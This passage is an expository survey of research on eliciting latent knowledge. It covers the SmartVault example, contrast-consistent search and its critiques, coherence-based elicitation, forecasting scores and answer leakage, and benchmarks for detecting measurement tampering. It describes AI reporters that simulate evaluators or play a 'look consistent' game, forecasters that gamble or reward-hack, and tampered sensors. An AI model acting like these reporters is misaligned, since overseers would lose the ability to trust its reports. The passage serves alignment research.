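Christiano and colleagues tried similar penalties. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only the definitions of a few human concepts in the predictor's terms, so a penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator. But if the predictor is very large and describes the world in unfamiliar terms, the translation can be longer than the model of a human, and the direct translator loses this advantage. They also found possible ways round their other penalties, including a penalty on inconsistent answers.

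These counterexamples describe situations that could arise but don't show how likely they are. Nobody has proved that a trained reporter would usually be a human simulator. But if a reporter trained on easy cases gets a perfect score, its trainer can't tell from that score whether it is a human simulator.

### Truth and belief

If the owner could open the vault after every answer, she would have the ground truth and could reject every false report. But she still couldn't reject every report that misrepresents what the model believes.

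Friedl and colleagues distinguish between truthful and honest answers. An answer is truthful if it matches the actual state of the world. It is honest if it is the answer that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the agent observes. If the diamond really is in the vault, there are four possibilities:

| The model believes | The model reports | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
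| In the vault | In the vault | Yes | Yes |
| In the vault | Gone | No | No |
| Gone | Gone | No | Yes |
| Gone | In the vault | Yes | No |

A check against the ground truth passes the last row and fails the third. Christiano and colleagues note the same problem with labels supplied by a human operator. If the operator's tampering also fools the predictor, the direct translator will accurately report the predictor's false belief, and training will penalize it for that.

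Cryptographic definitions of knowledge don't count extracting a false belief as a success. If an extractor outputs 89 as a factor of 8051, it has failed, even if the prover also believed that 89 was a factor. But if a probe reads "the diamond is in the vault" from a model and the diamond is gone, either the probe misread the model or it correctly read a false belief. Checking the vault can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need separate experiments to test what the model believes.

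Friedl and colleagues use the example of a football referee who relies on his linesmen to explain the two ways in which an honest statement can be false. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee trusts them, he will occasionally make an honest but wrong call, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who never make a mistake, but he wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, so he disallows a good goal. His call is also honest but wrong, although he had the information he needed to get it right.

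If both causes are absent, honest and truthful answers coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove this for agents whose observations determine the correct answer and whose model of the world is accurate enough, under some technical conditions, such as that the agent's answers affect only its reward. A check for truth is then also a check for honesty. But researchers would first have to establish that the agent meets these conditions, and a model that has only the identical recordings from worlds A and B doesn't meet them.

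A check for truth can also encourage honesty without verifying it in each case. If video officials who never make mistakes review every call and reward the referee for each correct one, a referee who cares only about the reward will always make the call he thinks is most likely to be correct. Even his wrong calls will then be honest.

A model in training differs from this referee because training also shapes its goals. Friedl and colleagues prove that training can go wrong even if all the feedback is correct. If an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training strategy that does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training may produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe. They call this agent the evaluation simulator, a general version of the human simulator. If the evaluator does make mistakes during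 training and an agent can learn to predict them, every agent that adapts optimally to all changes in its environment will be the evaluation simulator.

The theorem about perfect feedback depends heavily on the condition that the training strategy is "indifferent" between two agents, from which it follows almost immediately that the strategy may produce the worse one. Real training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. If answering honestly is simpler than imitating an evaluator, training may still produce an honest model.

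Harris and colleagues also show that a model can learn better behaviour than its feedback rewards. They trained a language model to judge one-digit sums with a reward that often favoured agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and each training prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. When the test prompt described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions. Results varied a lot between runs, and three of the nine failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree. The researchers could measure these error rates because anyone can check a one-digit sum. If they had trained a reporter for the SmartVault in the same way, they could not have counted its errors about undetectable thefts.

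### What the ELK report means by "knows"

One would expect the problem of eliciting latent knowledge to come with a definition of knowledge, but Christiano and colleagues say openly that they have no formal one. In an appendix, they list signs that a model gave a wrong answer although it knew a better one. Applied to the diamond, they are roughly as follows:

- The question is clearly about something in the world, and the two answers are very different.
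- The location of the diamond has observable effects, which the person asking the question approximately understands.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, and it answers correctly in cases where people can work out the truth.
- The location matters for the model's original task, so the best output would be different if the diamond were somewhere else.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the location, and the model has a lower loss because of it.
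- In the case at hand, this same feature gives the model a much lower loss than it would have if its wrong answer were the better one.

The last two conditions are the closest to an extractor, because they concern what the model computes rather than what it says. But Christiano and colleagues don't claim that a model must meet all the conditions to know something, and they don't know how to test the conditions in an arbitrary case. They write that until someone solves the problem, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment."

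This is enough for their research method, which they describe as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker invents a predictor for which that method would produce a bad reporter. Since the breaker decides how the imaginary predictor works, everyone can agree that it represents the theft. The breaker must also choose a clear case. If people believe that miasma causes the flu and the model represents viruses, it may be unclear what a correct answer about miasma would be, so this case doesn't count against the builder.

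Nobody decides in advance how a trained network will represent the world. To find a feature that tracks the diamond, a researcher would need reliable labels for thefts that people can't detect, and she has none. So she can use the criteria to show that a training method fails in an imagined case, but not that a particular answer is what a real model knows. Bellare and Goldreich's definition doesn't leave such a decision to human judgement because its conditions are exact, though it may be hard to prove that an extractor meets them.

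### Which questions can someone settle?

Many questions that people ask AI models have an efficient check. Factoring is one example. Another is formal proof, since a short program can check a proof line by line even if finding it took years. For such questions, it doesn't matter whether the answer came from a reliable extractor, a faulty one or a lucky guess.

For other questions, the data determine the answer but checking it takes too long, as with a winning move in Hex on a large board. Friedl and colleagues discuss a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are right, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say, and so miss the subtle faults she would miss. But if the code and its specification are complete, no information about the world is missing, and someone with more time or better tools could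 find the fault.

People can often settle a claim about the physical world later or with extra effort. In the 1840s, astronomers worked out Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, before anyone had knowingly observed Neptune. Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the predicted position. Friedl and colleagues use Neptune as an example of a hidden fact that later became observable. The owner of the diamond can likewise open the vault and have a jeweller examine the stone, unless opening the vault is too dangerous or the answer would come too late.

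If she owns thousands of vaults and can't open them all, she can test the reporter on a random sample. If the reporter were wrong about more than 1% of the vaults, it would have less than a 5% chance of being right about all 300 vaults in a random sample. So 300 correct answers are good evidence that its error rate is low. They don't show whether it is right about any particular unopened vault, and they are weak evidence of its accuracy on next year's vaults if the system finds new plans in the meantime.

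Some questions can never be settled directly. In another example from Friedl and colleagues, a model receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks whether the sun was shining. If nobody recorded the sunshine that day and no other trace of it remains, we can only estimate it from the measurements. Similarly, the owner can only estimate whether a robber would have got in last winter had she left the door unlocked, because she can't find out by opening the vault today.

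## Can consistency between answers replace the check?

The owner of the vault can't check the answer to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", but she can ask more questions and compare the answers. If a reporter's answers include both that the diamond is on the pedestal and that the pedestal is empty, she can tell without opening the vault that at least one of them is wrong. Several groups of researchers have tried to use this idea to build an extractor that searches a model for consistent answers, hoping that these are the answers the model knows to be true.

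### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. The researcher takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One statement in this contrast pair is true and the other is false, but she doesn't need to know which. She runs both through a language model and records the activations.

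The two sets of activations differ most obviously because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from those of each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements. The probe then computes a weighted sum of a statement's activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the statement is true.

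Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two parts. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ its output for the "No" statement, they are:

- the consistency loss, (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))², which is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1;
- the confidence loss, the square of the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻, which penalizes a probe for answering 0.5 to everything.

Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The second output implies an estimate of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for "Yes", so the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both is perfectly consistent, but its confidence loss is 0.25. To get an answer, one averages the two estimates for "Yes", 0.9 and 0.8, and compares the result, 0.85, with 0.5.

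Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on six language models and ten data sets, with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would be right half the time. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on most of the same data. For the other five, the method was right 71.2% of the time. Taking the answer the model rated more likely was right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made both answers equally frequent. A probe trained on the correct labels was right 83.7% of the time.

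They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models resisted this, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model didn't fall (it was 82.1% before and 83.8% after). The activations therefore still contained the right answers when the output was wrong, which is what a solution to ELK would need to exploit.

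All these figures come from questions with known answers. To trust the probe on other questions, we need a reason to think it finds truth rather than something else. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to have.

### A million labellings with zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no labelling of the questions can reach zero loss (their first theorem), so minimising the loss does not favour true labels.

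The proof starts by labeling each question "yes" or "no" by any rule, such as tossing a coin. If the label is "yes", the probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" statement and 0 for the "No" statement. If the label is "no", it does the opposite. The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. The smaller output is always 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. Both results hold whether or not the labels are correct.

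Twenty questions have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible labellings, and all of them reach zero loss, although only one is entirely correct and another gets every question wrong. Burns and colleagues knew that their loss doesn't determine which side means "true", and in their tests they counted whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. They suggested using conjunctions to settle it in principle. If A and B have different labels, then "A and B" must be false, so whichever label it receives means "false".

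But further logical checks of this kind can't single out the correct labelling. Once someone has labelled twenty unrelated statements, correctly or not, the rules of logic determine a label for every combination of them with "and", "or" and "not", without contradiction. Logic rules out some labellings only if the statements are connected, like "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "The pedestal is empty", which can't both be true.

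The second theorem covers probes whose loss isn't zero. Any such probe can be made to match any labelling by replacing both of its outputs p with 1 − p wherever it disagrees with the labelling, and this doesn't change its loss. In the example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no" but leaves the consistency loss at 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues had to correct the confidence loss for this theorem, because the original version rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Their version squares the smallest distance between either output and 0 or 1. That distance is 0.1 before and after the change, so the total loss is 0.02 both times.

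Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express a given labelling, and even if it can, training may not find it. The first limitation hardly matters with twenty questions, because a statement in these models has a thousand or more activations. That is usually enough for a linear probe to get arbitrarily close to zero loss for any labelling that uses both answers. When questions far outnumber activations, a linear probe can express only some labellings. Which of those it learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and nobody has shown that these factors make the true labelling more likely.

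### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what such probes learn in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Probes trained without labels did this well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. A substantial number of the fifty contrast-consistent probes they trained, which differed only in their random starting weights, now separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

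Real data sets rarely contain anything so strange, so the prompt in the next experiment described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies. It then presented a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. Another model, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

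In a third experiment, Alice classified texts by topic but gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt contained examples of this but not her opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did relatively well on other topics.

These probes may not have found Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the second experiment, a probe might only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the statement. Under either explanation, the probe has a low loss but doesn't report the sentiment of the review.

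The consistency loss also seems to contribute little to the method's successes. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which data vary most. When applied to the differences between the activations of each contrast pair, it gives much the same answers as contrast-consistent search, even though it does not use the laws of probability.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why. Let X and Y be the positions of the two statements of a pair along some direction. After the averages have been subtracted, the variance of X − Y equals

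E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY),

where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large if the positions are far from zero, which corresponds to confident outputs. The last term adds to the variance if X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistent outputs. The loss therefore rewards a probe for finding a direction in which the statements of each pair differ strongly, whatever that direction means.

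A probe may be able to tell "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts even though both statements in a pair contain the same word. This is because a network may represent combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of "positive" and "Banana" is present. That combination differs between the two statements, and it does so in opposite directions for "Banana" and "Shed" prompts.

Laurito and colleagues use this explanation to repair the method. They average the activations of the two statements in each pair, which should remove the difference between true and false but keep whatever the statements share. They group the pairs by these averages and subtract the mean activations separately within each group. If "Banana" and "Shed" prompts end up in different groups, this removes much of the distracting difference between them. The table gives their results for the language model Mistral-7B.

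| Test | Contrast-consistent search | With cluster normalization | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Misleading claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| Misleading claims, prompt about a careful professor | 76% | 76% | 81% |

The repair recovers more than half of the lost accuracy on the reviews, but it doesn't help in the last two tests, where the prompt either asks whether an answer is true or presents it as the work of Professor Smith, who avoids common myths. The claims are the same, so a probe for what the model knows should do equally well with both prompts. Laurito and colleagues say that their method can't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. They also found that Alice's stated opinion had weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues had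 found, and they couldn't reproduce the experiment about companies on three models.

### The "look consistent game"

Christiano and colleagues considered a broader consistency test in 2021, before any of these experiments. While training a reporter for the SmartVault, one could run the predictor on many inputs and compare the reporter's answers. Two almost identical action sequences might both involve tampering that is obvious in one video and invisible in the other. If the reporter mentions the tampering only where a person could see it, the reporter is probably a human simulator.

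A human simulator treats each input separately, so its answers may not be consistent across inputs. To avoid being caught, it would have to consider other inputs that the trainers might compare, of which there are exponentially many. Christiano and colleagues hoped that translating the predictor's view of the world would then take less computation than cheating.

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that plays the "look consistent game": it gives whatever answers pass the checks people can apply. They suspect that a successful strategy for this game always exists, because otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. People usually need other standards too, such as simplicity, to choose between several consistent stories. The strategy must also take little enough computation for training to select it. They argue that the computation it needs depends mainly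 on how people reason and much less on the size of the predictor, so if the predictor is complicated enough, cheating could take less computation than translating.

They admit that this argument is "very far from watertight" and that some consistency check may give the direct translator a large advantage. The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues supports the claim that a cheating strategy exists, at least when the only check compares a question with its negation. It doesn't show how much computation the strategy would need.

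### Why consistency tests work in proof checking

Consistency tests work well in probabilistically checkable proofs, which are written in a special format that lets a verifier check them by reading a few randomly chosen bits. If the claim is false, the verifier finds an error with substantial probability, no matter how the proof is written.

A simple version, with a very long proof, starts from a list of equations with twenty variables, each either 0 or 1. The witness is a solution to the equations. The prover writes a table with one entry for every set of variables, giving the sum of their values modulo 2. If the entry for {a} is 1 and the entry for {b} is 0, the entry for {a, b} must be 1. The verifier picks two random sets, adds their entries modulo 2, and compares the sum with the entry for the set of variables that occur in exactly one of them. If at least 10% of the table would have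 to change to make it fully consistent, the table fails this test at least 10% of the time, so a verifier who repeats the test enough times will almost certainly find an inconsistency.

These tests have the same weakness as contrast-consistent search. Every way of giving values to the twenty variables produces a table that passes them all, so there are again 1,048,576 perfect tables, whether or not the values solve the equations. That is why the verifier doesn't stop there. It picks a random selection of the equations, adds them together, and uses the table to see whether the prover's values satisfy the sum. If the values violate even one of the original equations, they violate this sum half the time. (In hard problems the equations contain products of variables, so the prover supplies a second table for the products, and the verifier also tests whether the two tables agree.)

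The consistency tests ensure that the table represents a single set of values. The verifier can then check those values against the equations, which it had from the start and which the prover can't change.

In Schnorr's protocol, the public key provides an independent check on the prover's responses. If a prover always uses the exponent 6 instead of the secret 7, the extractor will compute 6 from any two of its responses to the same commitment. The responses are consistent with one another, but 6 doesn't match the public key. The vault's owner can also require a reporter's answers about undetected thefts to agree with one another, but she has no equation or public key to check them against.

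### Labels that predict one another

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) look for an anchor in what the model learned from its training text. Most of them work at the AI company Anthropic, and Burns is one of them. They agree with Farquhar and colleagues that many features satisfy simple logical rules. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, therefore also requires the labels to be mutually predictable, which means that a pretrained language model can infer each label from all the others. The score of a set of labels is

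α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts.

One of their examples has four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. There are 16 ways to label them true or false. Only four are logically consistent, because exactly one statement in each opposing pair must be true. Of those four, the model's understanding of "harmless" favours the labelling in which honesty and correct code are more harmless.

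Trying every set of labels would take too long for thousands of examples, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and improves them step by step. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck too early. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

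| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal Coherence Maximization | Training on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true? (questions that invite misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from people) |

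These results were so close to those with correct labels that Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake. They removed the labels from the file and repeated the experiment, and one of them replicated the findings with different code. The method also reached 79.7% at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, while people managed about 60%. So at least on this task, people's ability to label the examples doesn't limit the method's accuracy.

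The logical rules mattered less than the mutual predictions. Removing the rules made the results only moderately worse on the questions that invite misconceptions. But on the comparisons of replies, the algorithm without them almost always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why methods like this can work. It treats coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and proves that optimizing for it succeeds when the pretrained model is a good approximation to the process that generated the data. The coherence step uses no labels, but the paper describes the whole procedure as semi-supervised because pretraining came first. If this is right, the outside information comes from the training text. That text contains a lot about school mathematics and common misconceptions, but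 it may contain nothing that reliably connects the predictor's variables with thefts that no person can detect.

Wen and colleagues demonstrated one such limit themselves. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that contains the word "sun", and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. The preference is consistent, but the model had no reason to associate it with good poetry, and the method did no better than guessing.

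A more dangerous case arises when the model has a concept that fits the data better than truth does. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built data sets to test this, among other problems, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested contrast-consistent search, several other probes and, in place of Internal Coherence Maximization itself, a related method that takes less compute. In that method, a model labels examples over several rounds, using its labels from each round as examples in the next.

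When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and changing the tense usually lowered it by less than 2. They suspect that agreement affects the model more than punctuation or tense does. In another test, they asked the model whether politicians' statements were factually correct. With nearly every method, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

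They also mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident only about the maths, but the methods were roughly as confident about the opinions. When at least 99% of the computer commands in the training set were safe, most methods became poor at recognizing malicious ones. The exception was a probe anchored to easy questions with known answers. It was trained on correct labels for simple comparisons of numbers, and it did well with the larger of two models but not with the smaller.

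Canavan and colleagues concede that some of their data sets are unrealistic, and they didn't test methods that retrain the model, such as Wen and colleagues' Internal Coherence Maximization. Their results therefore don't show that this method would fail in the same way, but they do show that good results on ordinary benchmarks are weak evidence of how a method will perform on data where some feature is more prominent than truth. People would use these methods mainly where they have no correct labels, so they might not notice the failure.

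### Agreement between several models

One could also compare the answers of different models. Economists developed a technique called peer prediction for questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as whether a restaurant meal was good. It rewards people for how well their reports predict other people's reports.

Suppose two AI models each examine evidence about a vault, and thieves have robbed half of all vaults. Each model's evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time, independently of the other's. If one model finds signs of a theft, the other will too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. So if the models are rewarded for agreeing and the other model reports honestly, the first does best by reporting the theft.

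Unfortunately, two models that always answer "safe" agree every time. One remedy is to subtract how often the models agree when each is asked about a different vault. For honest models this gives 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18, and for models that always answer "safe" it gives 1 − 1 = 0.

But suppose both models are human simulators with access to the same recording. Their answers about the same vault always match. If half the recordings look suspicious to a person, their answers about different vaults match half the time, so their score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, well above the honest score. The highest reward goes to answers based on whatever the models have most strongly in common. For human witnesses who have never met, that may be independent evidence of the truth, but copies of one model, or models trained on similar text, have many other things in common.

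### Consistent forecasts

Consistency tests suit forecasts because nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) test language models' forecasts against ten rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies.

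They measure a violation by the risk-free profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A trader bets against both, moving each price from 0.6 to 0.5. Under the market's rules, she loses ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 on the party that wins and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 on the party that loses. She makes about 0.04 whoever wins, so the forecaster's probabilities can't both be right.

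Paleka and colleagues ran these checks on forecasters built from eight language models. Among those that did no worse than random guessing, the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, but other checks gave little information. A consistency score may therefore help someone choose between forecasters before the outcomes are known.

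But making a forecaster more consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers to remove opportunities for riskless profit. It did better on the consistency checks they had used to adjust it, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy probably arose because better models tend to have more of both.

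Under Paleka and colleagues' definition of a check, every possible course of events must satisfy the rules, including those that won't happen. A forecaster could therefore invent a detailed future, assign probability 1 to everything in it and 0 to everything else, and pass all ten kinds of check. The same researchers have published 3,000 checks on questions that will be settled by 2028. If a forecaster clearly fails one today, its probabilities for those questions can't all be right, but a forecaster that passes all 3,000 may still be wrong about every event.

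## Can answers revealed later replace the check?

Once the outcomes of the events behind those 3,000 checks are known, anyone can score the forecasts against them. The vault's owner could use a similar delayed check. She can't check today whether the diamond is there, but she can write down the reporter's answer, open the vault next month, and reward or penalize the reporter according to what she finds.

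### A penalty that honesty minimizes

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a suitable penalty in 1950. If p is the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score is (p − y)², and lower is better. Suppose the reporter believes with 70% probability that the diamond is gone. Its expected penalty depends on what it reports:

| Reported probability | Penalty if the diamond is gone | Penalty if it is safe | Expected penalty |
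|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest report does best, and this is true for any belief. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, its expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is zero only if p = q. The second part comes from the forecaster's uncertainty and doesn't depend on the report. Scoring rules that make honesty the single best policy are called strictly proper. Counting correct answers isn't strictly proper, because a forecaster who thinks a claim is 70% likely gets the same credit for saying 51% or 99%.

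The owner can use such a rule without seeing the reporter's beliefs, but she has to assume that the reporter tries to minimize its expected penalty. A forecaster may have other aims. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers that maximized the chance of winning.

Suppose that every question in a contest depends on one election, which either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and gets a penalty of 0.25 per question. A gambler who treats one party's victory as certain gets 0 on every question if that party wins and 1 on every question if it loses. The gambler's expected penalty is 0.5 per question, twice the honest forecaster's, but half the time the gambler beats every honest rival. A company that tests many models and keeps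 the one with the lowest penalty may therefore end up with a gambler, even without any intent to gamble.

### Training on resolved questions

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used the Brier score to train a language model. They collected more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The model searched the web for evidence, with filters meant to block anything published after a cutoff date, then gave a probability.

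On 265 test questions, the small trained model scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, where lower is better. It beat four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 with 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. The 0.002 lead over Opus is weak evidence that it forecasts better. If two forecasters' penalties typically differ by 0.1 on a question, in either direction, luck alone will shift the difference between their averages over 265 questions by about 0.006.

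Luck also makes training harder. In three cases out of ten, a forecaster who rightly says 70% scores worse than one who says 50%. It takes about 84 independent questions for the expected gap between their scores to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a reward based on outcomes can favour a lucky guess over a well-supported forecast that turned out wrong.

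In their survey of this research, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) warn that rewarding a model for a single outcome can also teach it to write reasoning that merely rationalizes the outcome. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* describes a 2026 project that trained models to predict which of two research ideas would do better. When trained with reinforcement learning alone, the models consistently found ways to earn reward without doing the task properly, and their reasoning was incomplete.

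### How the answers leak

Several research groups have reported that language models match or beat human forecasters. Paleka and colleagues argue that these results are hard to trust. The best test is to record forecasts and wait for the outcomes, but that can take years. Researchers therefore usually run a backtest, in which they ask a model about recent events as if those events had not happened yet. The answer can then reach the model in several ways.

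The model's training text may describe the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a statement by the US central bank in 2021. A model trained on later commentary can recall that inflation rose after the statement, without having to infer it from the statement itself. Developers publish the date when a model's training text is supposed to end, but Paleka and colleagues found these dates unreliable.

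Search engines can also leak answers, even when limited to old pages. Website owners update pages without changing the date, and a modern ranking algorithm ranks pages higher if they later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020, they got pages about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

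The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher who builds a backtest in 2025 can include this question only because she died, since otherwise it would still be open. Questions such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" have the same problem, because they can only resolve early as "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a data set by Danny Halawi and colleagues revealed their answers this way, and at least 10% in one by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues.

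Questions written afterwards from news reports have a similar bias, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues find this bias in several datasets, including one they used for their earlier consistency checks. On one set of such questions, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

A model can also copy human forecasts. Many test questions come from betting websites, where the current odds are public. A model that looks up the odds and repeats them will do as well as the crowd, so comparing it with the crowd shows little about its own ability. Such a model is a human simulator. It reports what people believe and scores well because people are often right.

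A model that remembers an outcome does know it, so in that sense its high score is right. But the owner of the vault wants to know about a diamond whose location nobody has written about, and she can't learn anything about that from a score that comes from memory or copied odds. Xu et al. recommend testing models on questions that were still unresolved during training, which still requires waiting for the answers.

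### An experiment with the truth withheld

One can avoid the wait by building cases where the experimenters know the truth, keeping it out of training, and using it afterwards for scoring. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, did this with four data sets. The simplest consists of short computer programs based on the SmartVault. Each program starts with a list called "vault" that contains an object called "Diamond". A protector and a robber then carry out several actions, and the program takes three measurements:

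- the greatest shine of any object in the vault;
- the greatest hardness of any object;
- whether the printed contents of the vault include the word "Diamond".

All three measurements can be wrong together. The robber might remove the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other lines of code make the program report the right shine and print the right word. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, the measurements are good because the diamond is there.

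The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have all negative measurements, and 15% have measurements that disagree. A small language model learns to predict the measurements, and the task is to turn it into a detector of fake positives without labels showing which positives are fake.

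The most successful technique relies on failed tampering. If the measurements disagree, something has interfered with them, so Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish programs whose measurements disagreed from the trusted ones. They hoped it would also detect tampering that had falsified all three measurements.

Roger and colleagues scored each technique by the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This probe scored 0.93. They then used the spread of its scores, without any true labels, to choose a cutoff intended to let through 5% of the fakes. It let through 3.8%. The techniques did about as well on programs with kinds of action missing from the training data.

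Results on the other data sets were worse:

| Data set | What the detector should find out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Did it really make the money? | The same probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Texts that a model rewrites by a list of rules | Did the original text meet a certain condition? | The same probe beat simple methods but not a probe trained on the true labels |
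| Computer functions with test cases | Is the function correct, or does it only pass the tests? | No technique beat the simplest methods |

Roger and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about how close the best techniques came to a probe trained on the true labels. Its discussion section says some almost matched the probe on the vault programs and the stories, but its results section says none came close on either. Their online post, also titled *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, gives the more cautious version.

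Roger and colleagues also didn't withhold the true labels completely. They used them to choose which techniques to present in the main part of the paper, which may make those techniques look somewhat better than they are. More importantly, they wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so no AI system was trying to evade the detector.

They still consider tampering one of the easier cases of ELK, because a clumsy attempt may leave traces. A system that hacks only one of two cameras, for example, produces videos that don't match. But they concede that some tampering may leave no evidence even when it fails, and then the probe would have no examples to learn from.

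Later results for related detectors depend heavily on the model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests these detectors on models with planted knowledge. On questions about population, their average score was 0.91 for a Mistral model but 0.49 for a Meta model.

### Asking for oversight that nobody applied

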